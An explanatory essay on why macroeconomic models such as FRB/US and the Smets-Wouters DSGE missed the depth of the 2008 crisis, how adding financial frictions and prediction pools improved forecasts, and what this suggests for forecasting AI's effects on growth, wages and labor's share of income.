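# What the macroeconomic models that missed the 2008 crisis teach forecasters of AI's economic effects

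## What does a macroeconomic model do, and how can it leave something out?

A macroeconomic model is a set of equations that describes a whole economy, including how much it produces, what households and firms spend, how fast prices rise and how many people have jobs. Central banks and governments use these models to forecast the next few years and to compare policies before adopting one. Most of the models in use before 2008 had no working banking sector, and they gave little warning of how deep the coming recession would be. Economists have argued ever since about what was missing and why. Some economists now use models with much of the same mathematics to forecast AI's effects on growth, wages and jobs, and these models may also leave out something important.

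The models have grown as computers have become more powerful. In 1956 the economist Irma Adelman and her husband Frank, a physicist, began programming a 25-equation model of the US economy. FRB/US, the main model at the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed) since the mid-1990s, has about 380 equations, according to the Richmond Fed's *Computer Models at the Fed*. The principle has not changed. Miguel Faria-e-Castro, who runs the model at one of the Fed's regional banks, calls it "just a huge system of equations" in the St. Louis Fed's *Modeling the U.S. Economy* (2026). Consumption depends on output, interest rates and inflation, and inflation depends on consumption, so the computer has to solve the equations together.

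Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider (2014), in *The FRB/US Model*, describe some of those equations. Some households spend all their income every quarter, and others base their spending on what they expect to earn over their lifetimes. Firms adjust their workforce to wages and expected output, but slowly, because hiring and firing cost money. Inflation responds to expected inflation and to slack, meaning idle workers and capacity.

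Every such equation needs parameters, the numbers that set how strongly one quantity responds to another. The Fed's staff estimate most of them statistically from past data. For some long-run relationships, including how output depends on labor and capital, they choose values in line with other evidence, such as the shares of income that workers and owners of capital have received. Both methods rely on past data, and so do the tests of a model. Faria-e-Castro says that economists would not consider a model good if its results failed to match the historical data.

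The range around a forecast also comes from the historical record. Brayton and colleagues publish a baseline forecast (the single central path), then run the model 1,000 times with shocks drawn at random from the equations' past errors. In their 2014 illustration, the baseline for US growth three years ahead is 2.75 percent, and 90 percent of the runs fall between -0.2 and 5.7 percent. Because past errors set the width of this range, it doesn't reflect the possibility of an event unlike any in the record. This is one reason the Fed's staff adjust the model's forecasts by judgment. The Richmond Fed lists a major terrorist attack and a large financial crisis among the events that call for such adjustments.

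### Models of the cycle and models of the trend

The models that failed in 2008 were business-cycle models, which forecast how far an economy will depart from its trend over the next few years. A recession is a large fall below that trend. The standard research model of this kind at central banks was the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. In a DSGE model, households and firms plan ahead (dynamic), random shocks hit them (stochastic), and prices adjust until supply meets demand in all the model's markets together (general equilibrium). FRB/US does a similar job but has a looser structure and relies more on historical patterns in the data.

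Business-cycle models can show how an economy adjusts to a productivity gain, but the forecaster has to supply the size of the gain. Brayton and colleagues, for example, impose a permanent 1 percent productivity gain on FRB/US and trace the effects. The economy's capacity rises at once, while actual output lags behind it by as much as 0.8 percentage points and catches up after three to four years. In the meantime, inflation dips by 0.2 points and the central bank cuts interest rates.

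Growth models describe the trend itself, and most long-run forecasts of AI's effects use them. The standard one goes back to the economist Robert Solow's work in the 1950s. In it, each additional machine per worker adds less output than the one before, so a country that saves and invests more reaches a higher level of output but not a permanently faster rate of growth. In the long run, growth in output per worker depends entirely on technological progress, which many growth models assume continues at a constant rate. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, call such models exogenous growth models because the causes of technological progress lie outside them.

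Solow thought the separation of the two families was a weakness. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) said that growth theory still needed "a theory of deviations from the equilibrium growth path". He didn't think economists could get one by putting a business-cycle model on top of a growth model. A long slump cuts investment and leaves people out of work for years, so the economy comes out of it on a different growth path. He also judged the pricing of assets in turbulent times especially hard, speaking weeks after the stock market crash of October 1987. Teaching still keeps the subjects apart. The course text *Long Run Economic Growth Theory* describes growth theory as "not very closely connected to the study of business cycles".

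In 2008 forecasters missed a plunge below a trend that few of them were questioning. If AI sharply raises the growth rate or shrinks labor's share of income, and forecasters miss it, they will have been wrong about the trend itself. In a later version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out that growth theory rests on two regularities, a roughly constant growth rate of output per person and a roughly constant division of income between labor and capital, and that sufficiently capable AI could break both. A financial crash brought on by AI would be closer to the 2008 case, but leaving out banks does not make a growth model fail at its own task, as it did the models used to forecast recessions. Errors about the trend can also take longer to discover, because a business-cycle forecast can be checked against new data every quarter, while a wrong assumption about the trend can survive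 for years.

The two families overlap somewhat. Faria-e-Castro and a colleague have used the St. Louis Fed's DSGE model to study how the expectation of AI-driven productivity gains alone might affect output, investment and inflation. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, start from growth theory but stop at 2030, a business-cycle forecaster's horizon. They add workers who lose their jobs and need time to find new ones, but leave out business cycles and financial disruption, as they note in their caveats.

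### Output, productivity and the workers' share

A growth model is built around a production function, a formula that gives total output for any quantities of labor and capital (machines, buildings, software). The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers. If an economy produces $100 of output, and $60 goes to workers and $40 to the owners of capital, its labor share is 60 percent. Korinek and colleagues use this figure as the conventional US value.

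Now suppose output grows by 2 percent, to 102 dollars, while capital also grows by 2 percent and the number of workers by a third of a percent. If firms pay each input what its last unit adds to output, each input's growth contributes to output growth in proportion to the input's share of income. Capital then accounts for 0.4 × 2, or 0.8 points of growth, and labor for 0.6 × 0.33, or 0.2 points. Economists call the remaining 1 point, which does not come from more labor or more capital, total factor productivity (TFP) growth. Korinek and colleagues assume these same rates for a US economy without AI. Because TFP growth is a remainder, it reflects better technology and better management along with anything statisticians failed to count.

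Another number, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change. At an elasticity of 2, a 1 percent fall in the relative price of machines leads firms to use 2 percent more machines per worker. Trammell and Korinek give left and right shoes as an example of an elasticity of zero, since a cheaper left shoe is no reason to buy more left shoes than right ones. When the elasticity is below one, firms can't easily replace one input with the other, and an input that becomes much more plentiful earns a smaller share of income, whereas it earns a larger share when the elasticity is above one.

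To see the effect in the 100-dollar economy, double the capital while the number of workers and the technology stay the same. In the usual formula for a constant elasticity ε, output in dollars is

$$Y = 100\,(0.4\,k^{\rho} + 0.6)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\varepsilon - 1}{\varepsilon}$$

where k is the number of times the capital stock has multiplied, here 2. At an elasticity of exactly one the formula becomes 100 × k^0.4, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas form.

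| Elasticity of substitution | Total output (dollars) | Workers' income (dollars) | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the doubling | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 125 | 94 | 75% |
| 1 | 132 | 79 | 60% |
| 2 | 136 | 70 | 51% |

After one doubling of machines, the elasticity makes little difference to total output but a considerable difference to who receives it. With further doublings, output also depends heavily on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, output can never pass 167 dollars however many machines the economy adds, because the supply of workers limits it. At an elasticity of 2, output has no ceiling and reaches about 18,000 dollars after ten doublings. Workers then receive about 4 percent of it, which is still 13 times what they earned at the start.

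In the later version, Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity of substitution between labor and capital at no more than one. But economists estimated it from past machines, and according to *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of developing economies, the estimates concern traditional capital rather than AI. It is therefore hard to either rule out or support the table's last row with historical evidence alone.

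### Four ways to leave a cause out

When a forecast misses something, people often say it "wasn't in the model", which can mean four different things. Suppose a city's traffic office forecasts how long the morning drive will take, and one day the river floods the main bridge.

If the office's equations track cars, lanes and traffic lights but leave out the river, the river is an absent mechanism, and no change to the settings will make a run show a flooded bridge. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) discloses several gaps of this kind. Its simulated economy always produces at full capacity and has no banks, credit cycle or asset market, so displaced workers cannot cause a recession by spending less, and a bubble cannot form.

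Or the equations may let water on the road slow traffic, but the office has set the water's depth to zero. That is a switched-off mechanism, and changing one number brings it back. The Cobb-Douglas form is an example in economics. FRB/US uses it for the main production sector. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* uses it to combine ordinary capital with a bundle of AI and labor, so ordinary capital's share of income is constant by assumption and the elasticity can vary only inside the bundle. A Cobb-Douglas equation has no elasticity to adjust, but it counts as a switched-off mechanism because it is the case of the more general formula above in which the elasticity equals one.

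A good model of floods and traffic is an unused model if a university team has published it but the office doesn't run it. *Dynamic Prediction Pools* (Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide, 2013) reports that several central banks relied on a DSGE model without financial frictions. These frictions are the costs and limits on borrowing that become more severe when borrowers or lenders lose money. Models that included them were already in print.

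Finally, the office may have a flood scenario on file, give it a one-in-fifty chance, and publish the travel time for a dry morning. This is a low-weight scenario, and it is the hardest of the four to call a mistake, because a single flood does not prove that the one-in-fifty estimate was wrong. Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave a 14 percent chance to exceptionally rapid AI progress while forecasting US output close to its historical trend. Korinek and colleagues, by contrast, describe a modest, a substantial and an extreme scenario without giving any of them a probability, so a reader learns what each would involve but not how likely it is.

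Each kind of omission needs a different repair. If a mechanism is absent from the model, economists need to write new equations and perhaps do new research. If the mechanism is switched off, an afternoon spent changing a parameter value may be enough. If an institution ignored a model, it needs to change its practice. If forecasters gave a scenario low weight, they need a better argument about its probability.

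Leaving something out does not by itself make a model faulty. "All theory depends on assumptions which are not quite true", Solow wrote in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, the article that introduced his model. He called an assumption "crucial" if the conclusions depend sensitively on it, and asked that crucial assumptions be reasonably realistic. A traffic forecast can safely ignore continental drift because its conclusions don't depend on it. Whether an omission matters also depends on the model's purpose. Blanchard (2018), reviewing the state of DSGE models after the crisis, argued that economists need separate kinds of model for theory, policy and forecasting.

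Forecasts of AI's economic effects may leave out any of four crucial possibilities: explosive growth (growth whose rate itself keeps rising), a collapse in labor's share of income, a concentration of markets and wealth in few hands, and a financial crisis or slump in demand. Do current forecasts leave any of these out, and if so, in which of the four ways a model can omit something? Is any such omission comparable to the one economists made before 2008?

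## What did forecasters' models say before 2008, and what happened?

US house prices rose an average of 12½ percent a year from 2003 to 2005, according to *Monetary Policy and the Housing Bubble* (Dokko, Doyle and colleagues, 2009), a review by Federal Reserve Board economists. In late June 2005 the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the officials who set US interest rates, spent part of a two-day meeting on what would happen if prices fell. Five Federal Reserve System economists briefed them, and one had used a model to simulate a housing crash. Their slides, published in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2005), show the model's inputs and results.

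### The simulated crash

Joshua Gallin, of the Board's staff, first addressed whether houses were overpriced. He treated rent like the dividend on a share, so that a high price makes sense if the rent is high or the cost of owning is low. By that test, prices were well above what rents and the cost of owning justified, and he told the committee that houses might be overvalued by as much as 20 percent.

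Gallin also presented two statistical models of house prices. The simpler one used recent prices, incomes, unemployment and the cost of owning, and it projected that inflation-adjusted prices would still be growing about 4 percent a year at the end of 2006. The other also included the level of prices relative to rents, and it projected that prices would be falling nearly 2 percent a year. The staff forecast growth of about 1 percent. Adding a couple of variables was therefore enough to turn a projected boom into a decline, and Gallin concluded that either was possible given the evidence.

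John Williams, then at the San Francisco Fed, estimated what would happen to the economy if house prices were 20 percent below the path in the staff forecast by the end of 2007. Households would lose $3.6 trillion of wealth, about 30 percent of a year's GDP. Feeling poorer, they would eventually save nearly 1½ percentage points more of their income and spend that much less. *What Were They Thinking?* (Golub, Kaya and Reay, 2015), a study based on the FOMC's transcripts, identifies the model he used as FRB/US, and Williams confirmed this in a 2012 speech.

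He simulated the crash three times, adding another shock each time. The figures below are approximate and assume that the Fed follows a Taylor rule, a formula that sets its interest rate based on inflation and the gap between output and capacity.

| What goes wrong | Peak unemployment | Lowest Fed interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| House prices end 20 percent below forecast | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| House prices fall, and worried consumers cut spending and stop borrowing against their homes | 5.9% | 2.1% |
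| All of the above, and the premium on long-term bonds rises by 0.75 points | 6.0% | 1.2% |

Without a crash, unemployment would have stayed a little above 5 percent, so the worst version added about one percentage point to it. Williams also simulated a central bank that responds perfectly because it knows what is coming. That bank cut its rate below 1 percent by mid-2006, and unemployment barely changed.

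No real central bank has such foresight. A rate below 1 percent also left little room for further cuts, since it is close to zero. Williams warned the committee that it had a noticeably smaller cushion for rate cuts than in early 2000. A somewhat larger shock would have used up that cushion, and in 2012 he told an audience in New York that, according to a range of policy rules, rates should have been substantially negative in the preceding years.

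### What the model could not produce

According to Golub and colleagues, house prices in FRB/US affected the economy mainly through household wealth. Williams added the nervous consumers and the more expensive bonds as separate assumptions. In the exercise, no borrowers defaulted, no lenders lost money, no investors pulled their funds out of lenders, and no banks cut back their lending. Williams later said in *Discussion of "Housing, Monetary Policy, and the Recovery"* (2012) that the model had not explicitly included credit constraints or deleveraging (households and firms spending less in order to pay down debt).

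Suppose a family buys a house for $300,000, using $30,000 of its own money and a $270,000 loan. The price then falls by 20 percent, to $240,000. In a model with only a wealth effect, the family is $60,000 poorer and spends a bit less each year. But the family also owes $30,000 more than the house is worth. If it loses its income and defaults, the lender loses that $30,000. If the lender financed the loan with $20,000 of its own money and $250,000 of borrowed money, it is now insolvent, and its creditors each have good reason to withdraw their money before the others do. Lenders in this position stop lending, even to firms that have nothing to do with housing.

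The same gap affected a comparison Williams made. He told the committee that overvalued shares in early 2000 had been twice as large a potential problem as overvalued houses, since correcting share prices implied a loss of $6.7 trillion, or 70 percent of GDP. The comparison depends on a dollar lost on houses doing the same harm as a dollar lost on shares, which is much less plausible when people have bought the houses with borrowed money and the lenders are themselves deep in debt.

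The only financial element in the exercise, the bond premium, also differed from what happened in 2008. Williams raised the extra return that investors demand for holding long-term bonds of any kind. In 2008 investors fled to safe assets, and risky borrowers had to pay far more than safe ones. The exercise did not include this rise in credit spreads.

### What the committee heard about lenders

Andreas Lehnert of the Board's staff briefed the committee separately on mortgages. He reported that most borrowers owed much less than their homes were worth and that delinquencies were low. Loans packaged into private pools and sold to investors in slices had doubled in two years to about $1.2 trillion, out of $8.3 trillion of home mortgage debt. Lehnert acknowledged that these pools held relatively risky mortgages but called the pools "exceptionally transparent". According to Golub and colleagues,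 he also said that mortgage insurers had a historically large cushion against losses.

Most of this reassurance depended on house prices staying high. Lehnert attributed the low delinquencies to rapidly rising prices, and his slides included an estimate that a 30 percent fall would leave about 35 percent of borrowers owing more than their homes were worth. Williams's simulation did not include that figure, and FRB/US had no equation that could have used it.

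Glenn Rudebusch, also of the San Francisco Fed, showed the committee a slide with a decision tree for dealing with any asset bubble. Under one branch he wrote that the fallout "may include a severe financial crisis", and he also spoke of a credit crunch. But he gave no probability for a crisis and no estimate of its effect on output or jobs, whereas Williams gave numbers to the nearest tenth of a point. A financial crisis was missing from the model, and in the discussion it was at most a scenario given little weight.

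Some officials were uneasy. Jack Guynn, president of the Atlanta Fed, said his bank supervisors regarded parts of the Florida market as "an accident waiting to happen". Susan Bies, a Fed governor, worried that lenders who sold their loans had little reason to be careful, and asked where market discipline would come from. But Michael Moskow of the Chicago Fed "found the information comforting", and by the end of the second day Bies was pointing to the banks' record profits and capital. Golub and colleagues judge that the committee came away optimistic.

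When the FOMC discussed housing again in December 2006, several members said that housing and cars were sluggish but the rest of the economy was doing well. Ben Bernanke, by then the chairman, estimated that the weak sectors made up about 15 percent of the economy. In September 2007, with markets already in trouble, the Fed's research director David Stockton told the committee that much of what had occurred "doesn't even directly feed into our models".

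### What happened

House prices peaked in 2006 and had fallen almost exactly 20 percent by August 2008. The Fed had cut its interest rate from 5¼ to 2 percent, and unemployment was 6.1 percent. Williams pointed out in 2012 that these figures were very close to his simulation, in which the interest rate fell by about three percentage points and unemployment rose by about one.

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, 2008, and markets and the economy fell sharply. The official unemployment rate reached 10 percent in October 2009, four percentage points above the worst result in the June 2005 exercise. Output fell by about 5 percent over the four worst quarters of the recession, according to an estimate in *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession* (Potter, 2011).

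Williams concluded that the crash in house prices would not have been disastrous if it had not set off a financial crisis. His conclusion has some merit, although he was assessing his own work, and the model's match with the August 2008 figures is less clean than it looks. Credit markets had been under strain for a year, so those figures probably include some damage that the model could not produce. The larger problem is that the housing collapse helped cause the financial crisis. Williams agreed in the same speech that few would dispute its critical role in triggering it. FRB/US gave a reasonable estimate of what happens when house prices fall and lenders are unharmed, but the committee needed an estimate that included any damage to lenders.

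The geography of the recession also suggests that lost housing wealth caused only part of it. States with bigger falls in house prices lost more jobs, as we would expect if lost wealth reduced spending. But unemployment also rose substantially in most states where prices had fallen less than average, and in early 2012 it was still above its pre-recession level in every state. Williams attributed this to the effects of the financial crisis on credit, confidence and spending nationwide. Some of the rise may have come from falling demand spreading from one state to another, which his comparison can't separate out.

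### The wider forecast record

Other forecasters did no better. Bloomberg's *What Are Economists Getting Wrong Today?* reports a finding by Prakash Loungani, an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), about the 49 countries that were in recession in 2009. A year earlier, the consensus forecasts, which average the predictions of many economists, had not predicted any of those recessions. A wider count, in a column excerpted by the finance blog Naked Capitalism (2014), covers 62 recessions in 2008 and 2009, none of which forecasters had predicted as the previous year ended.

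However, this is weaker evidence against models without banks than it first appears, because forecasters usually miss the start of a recession. Loungani found that the consensus foresaw only 2 of 60 recessions a year ahead in the 1990s, and most recessions of 2011 and 2012 surprised forecasters again. The 2008 forecasts were unusual in how far they underestimated the depth of the recession, even once forecasters could see a downturn coming.

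Simon Potter, then a senior economist at the New York Fed, documented his own institution's forecasting errors. In October 2007 its staff forecast growth of 2.6 percent for 2008. Based on forecast errors from 1986 to 2006, there was a 70 percent chance that actual growth would fall between 1.3 and 3.9 percent. Early official estimates were only mildly negative, but by 2011 the estimate was -3.3 percent. In April 2008 the staff's forecast of unemployment at the end of 2009 was 4.4 points too low, or more than six million people, compared with a usual error of 0.7 points. If errors followed a bell curve, a miss that large would be a six-standard-deviation event, which should practically never occur. Potter concluded, surely correctly, that the bell curve was the wrong assumption.

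Those ranges were narrow because economists had measured them during the Great Moderation, the period from the mid-1980s to 2007 when recessions were rare and mild. Ng and Tambalotti (2012), in *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession*, also from the New York Fed, set out to measure how much those calm years contributed to making such a deep recession look nearly impossible.

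Potter's colleagues did use their judgment to widen the downside of their forecast range, and in April 2008 they were somewhat gloomier about a severe downturn than private forecasters were. But they didn't give more than a 15 percent chance to a recession as deep as the one under way until the autumn of 2008. Robert Barro, a Harvard economist who advised the bank, noticed that US share prices had fallen about as far as they had in countries that went on to suffer depressions. When the staff took that into account, using the same forecast but a longer, international record, their estimate of the chance rose to about 50 percent.

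Potter named three failures. The staff had not found convincing evidence that houses were overvalued, so they played down the risk of a large fall in prices, when much weaker evidence should have been enough to prepare for one. They had not studied new kinds of mortgage finance, partly because they assumed that markets were pricing the risks correctly. And they gave too little weight to the feedback between the financial system and the rest of the economy, in which losses reduce lending, less lending weakens the economy, and a weaker economy causes more losses. He thought the complacency caused by the Great Moderation did more harm than any of these.

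Only the feedback failure was clearly a gap in the equations. Potter writes that the staff understood the risk of a financial crisis from mid-2007 but could not connect it to jobs and output until 2008. A model containing that connection would have helped, and whether one was available depends on the research of the 1980s and 1990s. The other failures were errors of judgment about what to investigate and how much proof to require, which people can make with any model.

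The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of Run-Up to Crisis* (2011) reached a similar verdict on the fund, finding that it had fallen short in its job of warning member countries and had been overconfident between 2004 and 2007. As late as the summer of 2008, the fund's management believed that the US had "avoided a hard landing", according to a news report reposted by the blog Tax Research UK (2011). The office blamed groupthink, intellectual capture, a belief that a major crisis in a large rich country was unlikely, and incomplete methods of analysis. The fund's economists had concentrated on traditional macroeconomic approaches and missed the risks building up inside financial systems. Of the four causes, only the incomplete methods concern models, and they probably contributed to the others, because economists whose models leave out banks have little reason to ask about them.

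The way the Fed organized its staff also played a part. In an interview with the Yale Program on Financial Stability (2022), Potter recalled that research economists at the New York Fed had once worked inside departments such as bank supervision. The bank moved them into a separate research group in the mid-1990s, and he thought they could have worked more productively with the supervisors in the years before the crisis. Golub and colleagues found the same separation at the top of the Fed. Between 1996 and 2007 the FOMC held eight regular meetings a year, and staff from the division that inspected banks took part in four of them.

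## Was the role of banks unknown before 2008, or known and not used?

Long before 2008, economists had described how financial losses deepen a recession, and Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman during the crisis, had helped write the best-known model of it. Several central banks still relied on a model without that mechanism. After the crisis, economists at the New York Fed and the University of Pennsylvania ran both kinds of model on the data that forecasters had at the time, which gives a fairly good estimate of how much the omission hurt the forecasts.

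### The standard model

*Shocks and frictions in US business cycles* (Smets and Wouters, 2007) presented the DSGE model that these central banks used. In it, firms can reset prices and wages only occasionally, consumers are slow to change their habits, and firms pay extra costs for changing investment quickly. Smets and Wouters estimated the model on seven series of US data: output, consumption, investment, real wages, hours worked, inflation and the Fed's policy interest rate. Central banks had a respectable reason to adopt it, because its forecasts could compete with those of Bayesian vector autoregressions, statistical models that predict each series from the recent past of all of them.

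The policy rate was the only financial series among the seven. In the model, the return firms expect on new machines and buildings equals the safe interest rate plus a random term that nothing in the model explains. Any firm with a good enough project can therefore finance it, however much the firm already owes. Past losses never make a borrower look riskier, so a fall in asset prices can't make credit more expensive.

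The random term also makes the omission hard to notice. In *DSGE Model-Based Forecasting*, Del Negro and Schorfheide (2012) used a slightly extended version of this model to estimate what caused the recession of 2008 and 2009. The model attributed the fall in output mainly to that random term and to a second one, which governs how efficiently savings turn into new capital. Del Negro and Schorfheide interpreted both terms as stand-ins for trouble in financial markets. So a model without lenders can account for a financial crisis after the event by attributing it to random shocks. A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that a model contains the important causes. In *Risk Shocks*, Christiano, Motto and Rostagno (2014) later fitted a model with financial frictions to US data and found that changes in how risky borrowers are were the most important source of business cycles.

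### The financial accelerator

Economists had described the missing mechanism long before 2008. Irving Fisher wrote about a spiral of debt and falling prices in 1933, and in 1983 Ben Bernanke published an article on how failing banks and bankrupt borrowers had worsened the Great Depression. *Agency Costs, Collateral, and Business Fluctuations* (Bernanke and Gertler, 1986) put the idea into a formal model. In bad times borrowers have less collateral, so borrowing costs more, firms invest less and output falls further. *The Financial Accelerator in a Quantitative Business Cycle Framework* (Bernanke, Gertler and Gilchrist, 1999) presented a version with sticky prices that economists could compare with data. In this model, the mechanism significantly influenced the business cycle under reasonable parameter values.

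The accelerator works through the external finance premium, the extra cost of raising money from outsiders instead of using one's own. In *The Financial Accelerator and the Credit Channel*, a speech he gave as Fed chairman, Bernanke (2007) explained why the premium exists and changes. Lenders must spend money to judge a borrower's prospects and monitor what the borrower does. Borrowers with a lot of their own money at stake have good reason to choose projects carefully, so lenders can monitor them less and charge them less. When the borrower's stake shrinks, the premium rises.

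The New York Fed economists added this mechanism to the Smets-Wouters model by replacing the equation for the return on capital with

$$s_t = b_t + \zeta\,(q_t + k_t - n_t) + \sigma_t$$

Here s is the credit spread, the gap between the return that firms must earn on capital and the safe rate, and b is the same unexplained random term as before. The price of capital, the amount of capital and the net worth of the firms' owners are q, k and n, all in logarithms and measured from their normal levels, so the bracket measures leverage, the ratio of a firm's assets to its own money. The last term, σ, represents changes in how risky borrowers are. If ζ and σ are zero, the equation becomes the one in the standard model, which is therefore a special case of the accelerator model.

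Before looking at the data, the economists centered their estimate of ζ on 0.05. At that value, a 1 percent increase in leverage raises the quarterly spread by 0.05 percentage points, or 0.2 points at an annual rate. A hypothetical firm owns machines worth $100 million and owes $50 million, so its net worth is $50 million. It can borrow at 6 percent, the safe rate of 4 percent plus a premium of 2 points, and plans to build a plant that would return 7 percent a year.

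The price of machines then falls by 5 percent. The firm's assets are worth $95 million, but it still owes $50 million, so its net worth drops to $45 million, a loss of 10 percent. Leverage rises from 2 to 2.11. The premium rises by 1.1 points, new borrowing costs 7.1 percent, and the firm cancels the plant. Other firms in the same position also cancel projects, which reduces the demand for machines. Suppose the price then falls by another 2 percent. The firm's net worth is now $43.1 million and its borrowing cost is 7.5 percent, so projects that survived the first round are no longer worthwhile. Each round is normally smaller than the one before, so the process ends, but the total fall in investment is much larger than the first price drop alone would have caused.

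How strong the effect is depends on how much the firm owed to begin with.

| Debt on $100 million of machines | Net worth before | Net worth after a 5% price fall | Rise in annual premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $80 million | $75 million | 0.3 points |
| $50 million | $50 million | $45 million | 1.1 points |
| $80 million | $20 million | $15 million | 4.7 points |

All three firms lose $5 million. A model with only a wealth effect, like the one in the Fed's June 2005 exercise, would treat the three losses as equivalent.

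Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and John Moore published a related model, *Credit Cycles*, in 1997. In it, lenders lend no more than the value of the borrower's collateral, such as land. When land prices fall, borrowers have to cut their debts and buy less land, which pushes prices down further. An estimated DSGE model was also ready for use by the summer of 2007. Working at the Bank of Canada, Christensen and Dib fitted the 1999 mechanism to data in *The financial accelerator in an estimated New Keynesian model* (2008), which the journal put online in June 2007.

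### What the better model would have predicted

Del Negro and Schorfheide forecast US growth from three past dates, using the data as it stood on each date, before later revisions. They compared the standard model with a version that included the accelerator and also used data on credit spreads, the gap between the interest rates on medium-grade corporate bonds and ten-year government bonds. They made a third forecast by updating the accelerator version with the spread and the policy rate for the quarter that had just ended, for which output figures did not yet exist. Their benchmark was the Blue Chip consensus forecast of private economists.

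In October 2007, soon after the first trouble in credit markets, the Blue Chip forecasters expected annual growth of at least 2 percent. All the models predicted lower growth and came closer to the slowdown of the following months, but none predicted a collapse. In July 2008, the standard model and the Blue Chip forecasters predicted a weak year without a contraction, followed by a recovery in 2009. The versions with frictions predicted roughly zero growth for the last quarter of 2008 and no strong rebound in 2009. They also assigned a much higher probability to a bad outcome. The actual fall in output in the last quarter of 2008 was just outside their 90 percent range.

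The third date, January 10, 2009, came after Lehman Brothers failed. The table gives growth forecasts for the last quarter of 2008, which had ended ten days earlier. The rates are quarterly, not annual.

| Forecast of January 10, 2009 | Growth, last quarter of 2008 |
|---|---|
| Standard model | about +0.5% |
| Model with frictions, data to September | about 0% |
| Model with frictions, plus the latest spread and policy rate | about -1.3% |
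| Blue Chip consensus | about -1.3% |
| Actual, as measured in 2011 | about -1.7% |

In a New York Fed blog post about these results, Del Negro, Herbst and Schorfheide described the standard model as being in "la-la land". It was given no data on the panic and had no equation that could have used them. Adding the accelerator was not enough on its own. Lehman failed only two weeks before the end of the third quarter, so its failure hardly changed that quarter's average credit spread, and the model with frictions could not predict the crash until it was given the fourth-quarter spread.

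The model's predictions for the following years are more impressive than its forecast for a quarter that was already over. Everything in the model with frictions had been public before 2008. In *Inflation in the Great Recession and New Keynesian Models*, Del Negro, Giannoni and Schorfheide (2014) estimated it on data from 1964 to the third quarter of 2008, then forecast from December 2008 using the fourth-quarter spread. The model predicted a sharp contraction and a very slow recovery. Its forecast for the level of output in the third quarter of 2012, almost four years ahead, was very close to the actual figure. Unlike a simpler model based on unemployment, it did not predict deflation.

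The model matched output closely, but firms' costs fell much more than it had forecast, and the Fed's interest rate stayed near zero for years when the model had forecast a rise. That match, in one episode, doesn't prove that the whole model was right.

The more serious limit is that the model took the jump in credit spreads as an input. In their paper on prediction pools, Del Negro and colleagues state that no DSGE model then available would have forecast the Lehman crisis. Officials could not have used the model with frictions in 2006 to predict that a crisis was coming. In late 2008, they could have used it to forecast years of weak output instead of a quick rebound, which would have been valuable because governments were deciding how much to spend on stimulus.

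Readers of Noahpinion's *DSGE + financial frictions = macro that works?* (2013), a blog post by the economist Noah Smith, suspected that the researchers had adjusted the model until it fitted the recession. Smith pointed out that they had estimated its parameters only on earlier data. Hindsight could still have influenced their choice of model. By 2012 it was well known that the recession had started in finance, but in 2006 a forecaster would have had to choose financial frictions over many other possible additions. The researchers did, however, follow methods published in 1999 and 2003.

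### Why forecasters had a reason not to use it

Del Negro and Schorfheide also compared the two models' forecasts of growth a year ahead, from the early 1990s to 2011. The standard model's central forecast was more accurate on average and in calm years such as the late 1990s, but the model with frictions did better during the financial crisis. A forecaster in 2006 who judged the models by their recent errors could have concluded that the frictions only added noise.

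The average error doesn't show how much probability a model gave to what actually happened, and the results look very different when that is measured. Economists measure it with the forecast density, the height of the model's probability curve at the value that later occurs. A higher density means the model gave that outcome more probability. Economists then take the logarithm of the density, called the log score, and add up the scores over time.

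A prediction pool mixes the probability forecasts of two or more models. For two models the formula is

$$p(y_t \mid \lambda) = \lambda\,p(y_t \mid M_1) + (1-\lambda)\,p(y_t \mid M_2), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

where y is the outcome, M₁ is the model with frictions, M₂ is the standard model, and λ is the weight on the model with frictions. In the original version, by John Geweke and Gianni Amisano, the forecaster picks the single λ that would have produced the highest total log score so far. Del Negro and colleagues let λ drift, so that the mix can change when one model starts to do better.

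In a made-up example, the standard model gives the outcome a density of 0.40 in a calm quarter, and the model with frictions gives it 0.35. In a crisis quarter, the standard model gives the outcome a density of 0.001, and the model with frictions gives it 0.05.

| | Standard model | Model with frictions | Pool with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density, calm quarter | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.375 |
| Density, crisis quarter | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.0255 |
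| Total log score, 29 calm quarters and one crisis quarter | -33.5 | -33.4 | -32.1 |

In each calm quarter the standard model gains ln(0.40/0.35), or 0.13 points. In the crisis quarter it loses ln(0.05/0.001), or 3.9 points. One crisis quarter therefore cancels the gains from about 29 calm quarters, or more than seven years. The pool beats both models because it never puts all its weight on the wrong one.

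The example also shows how little this protection lowers the score in calm times. With equal weights, the pool scores 0.065 points less than the standard model in a calm quarter and 3.2 points more in the crisis quarter, so it scores higher on average if a crisis quarter comes at least once every twelve years or so. With only 10 percent of the weight on the model with frictions, one crisis quarter every 35 years is enough.

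In the actual data, for forecasts made between 1992 and 2011, the standard model's total log score was -306.3 and the model with frictions scored -259.6. Most of the 47-point difference comes from one recession. Each forecast covered average growth over four quarters, so a single terrible quarter lowered several scores in a row. Over so short a period, the totals are poor evidence of how the models would compare in the long run, but they are better evidence that the standard model fell much further behind in turmoil than it got ahead in calm years.

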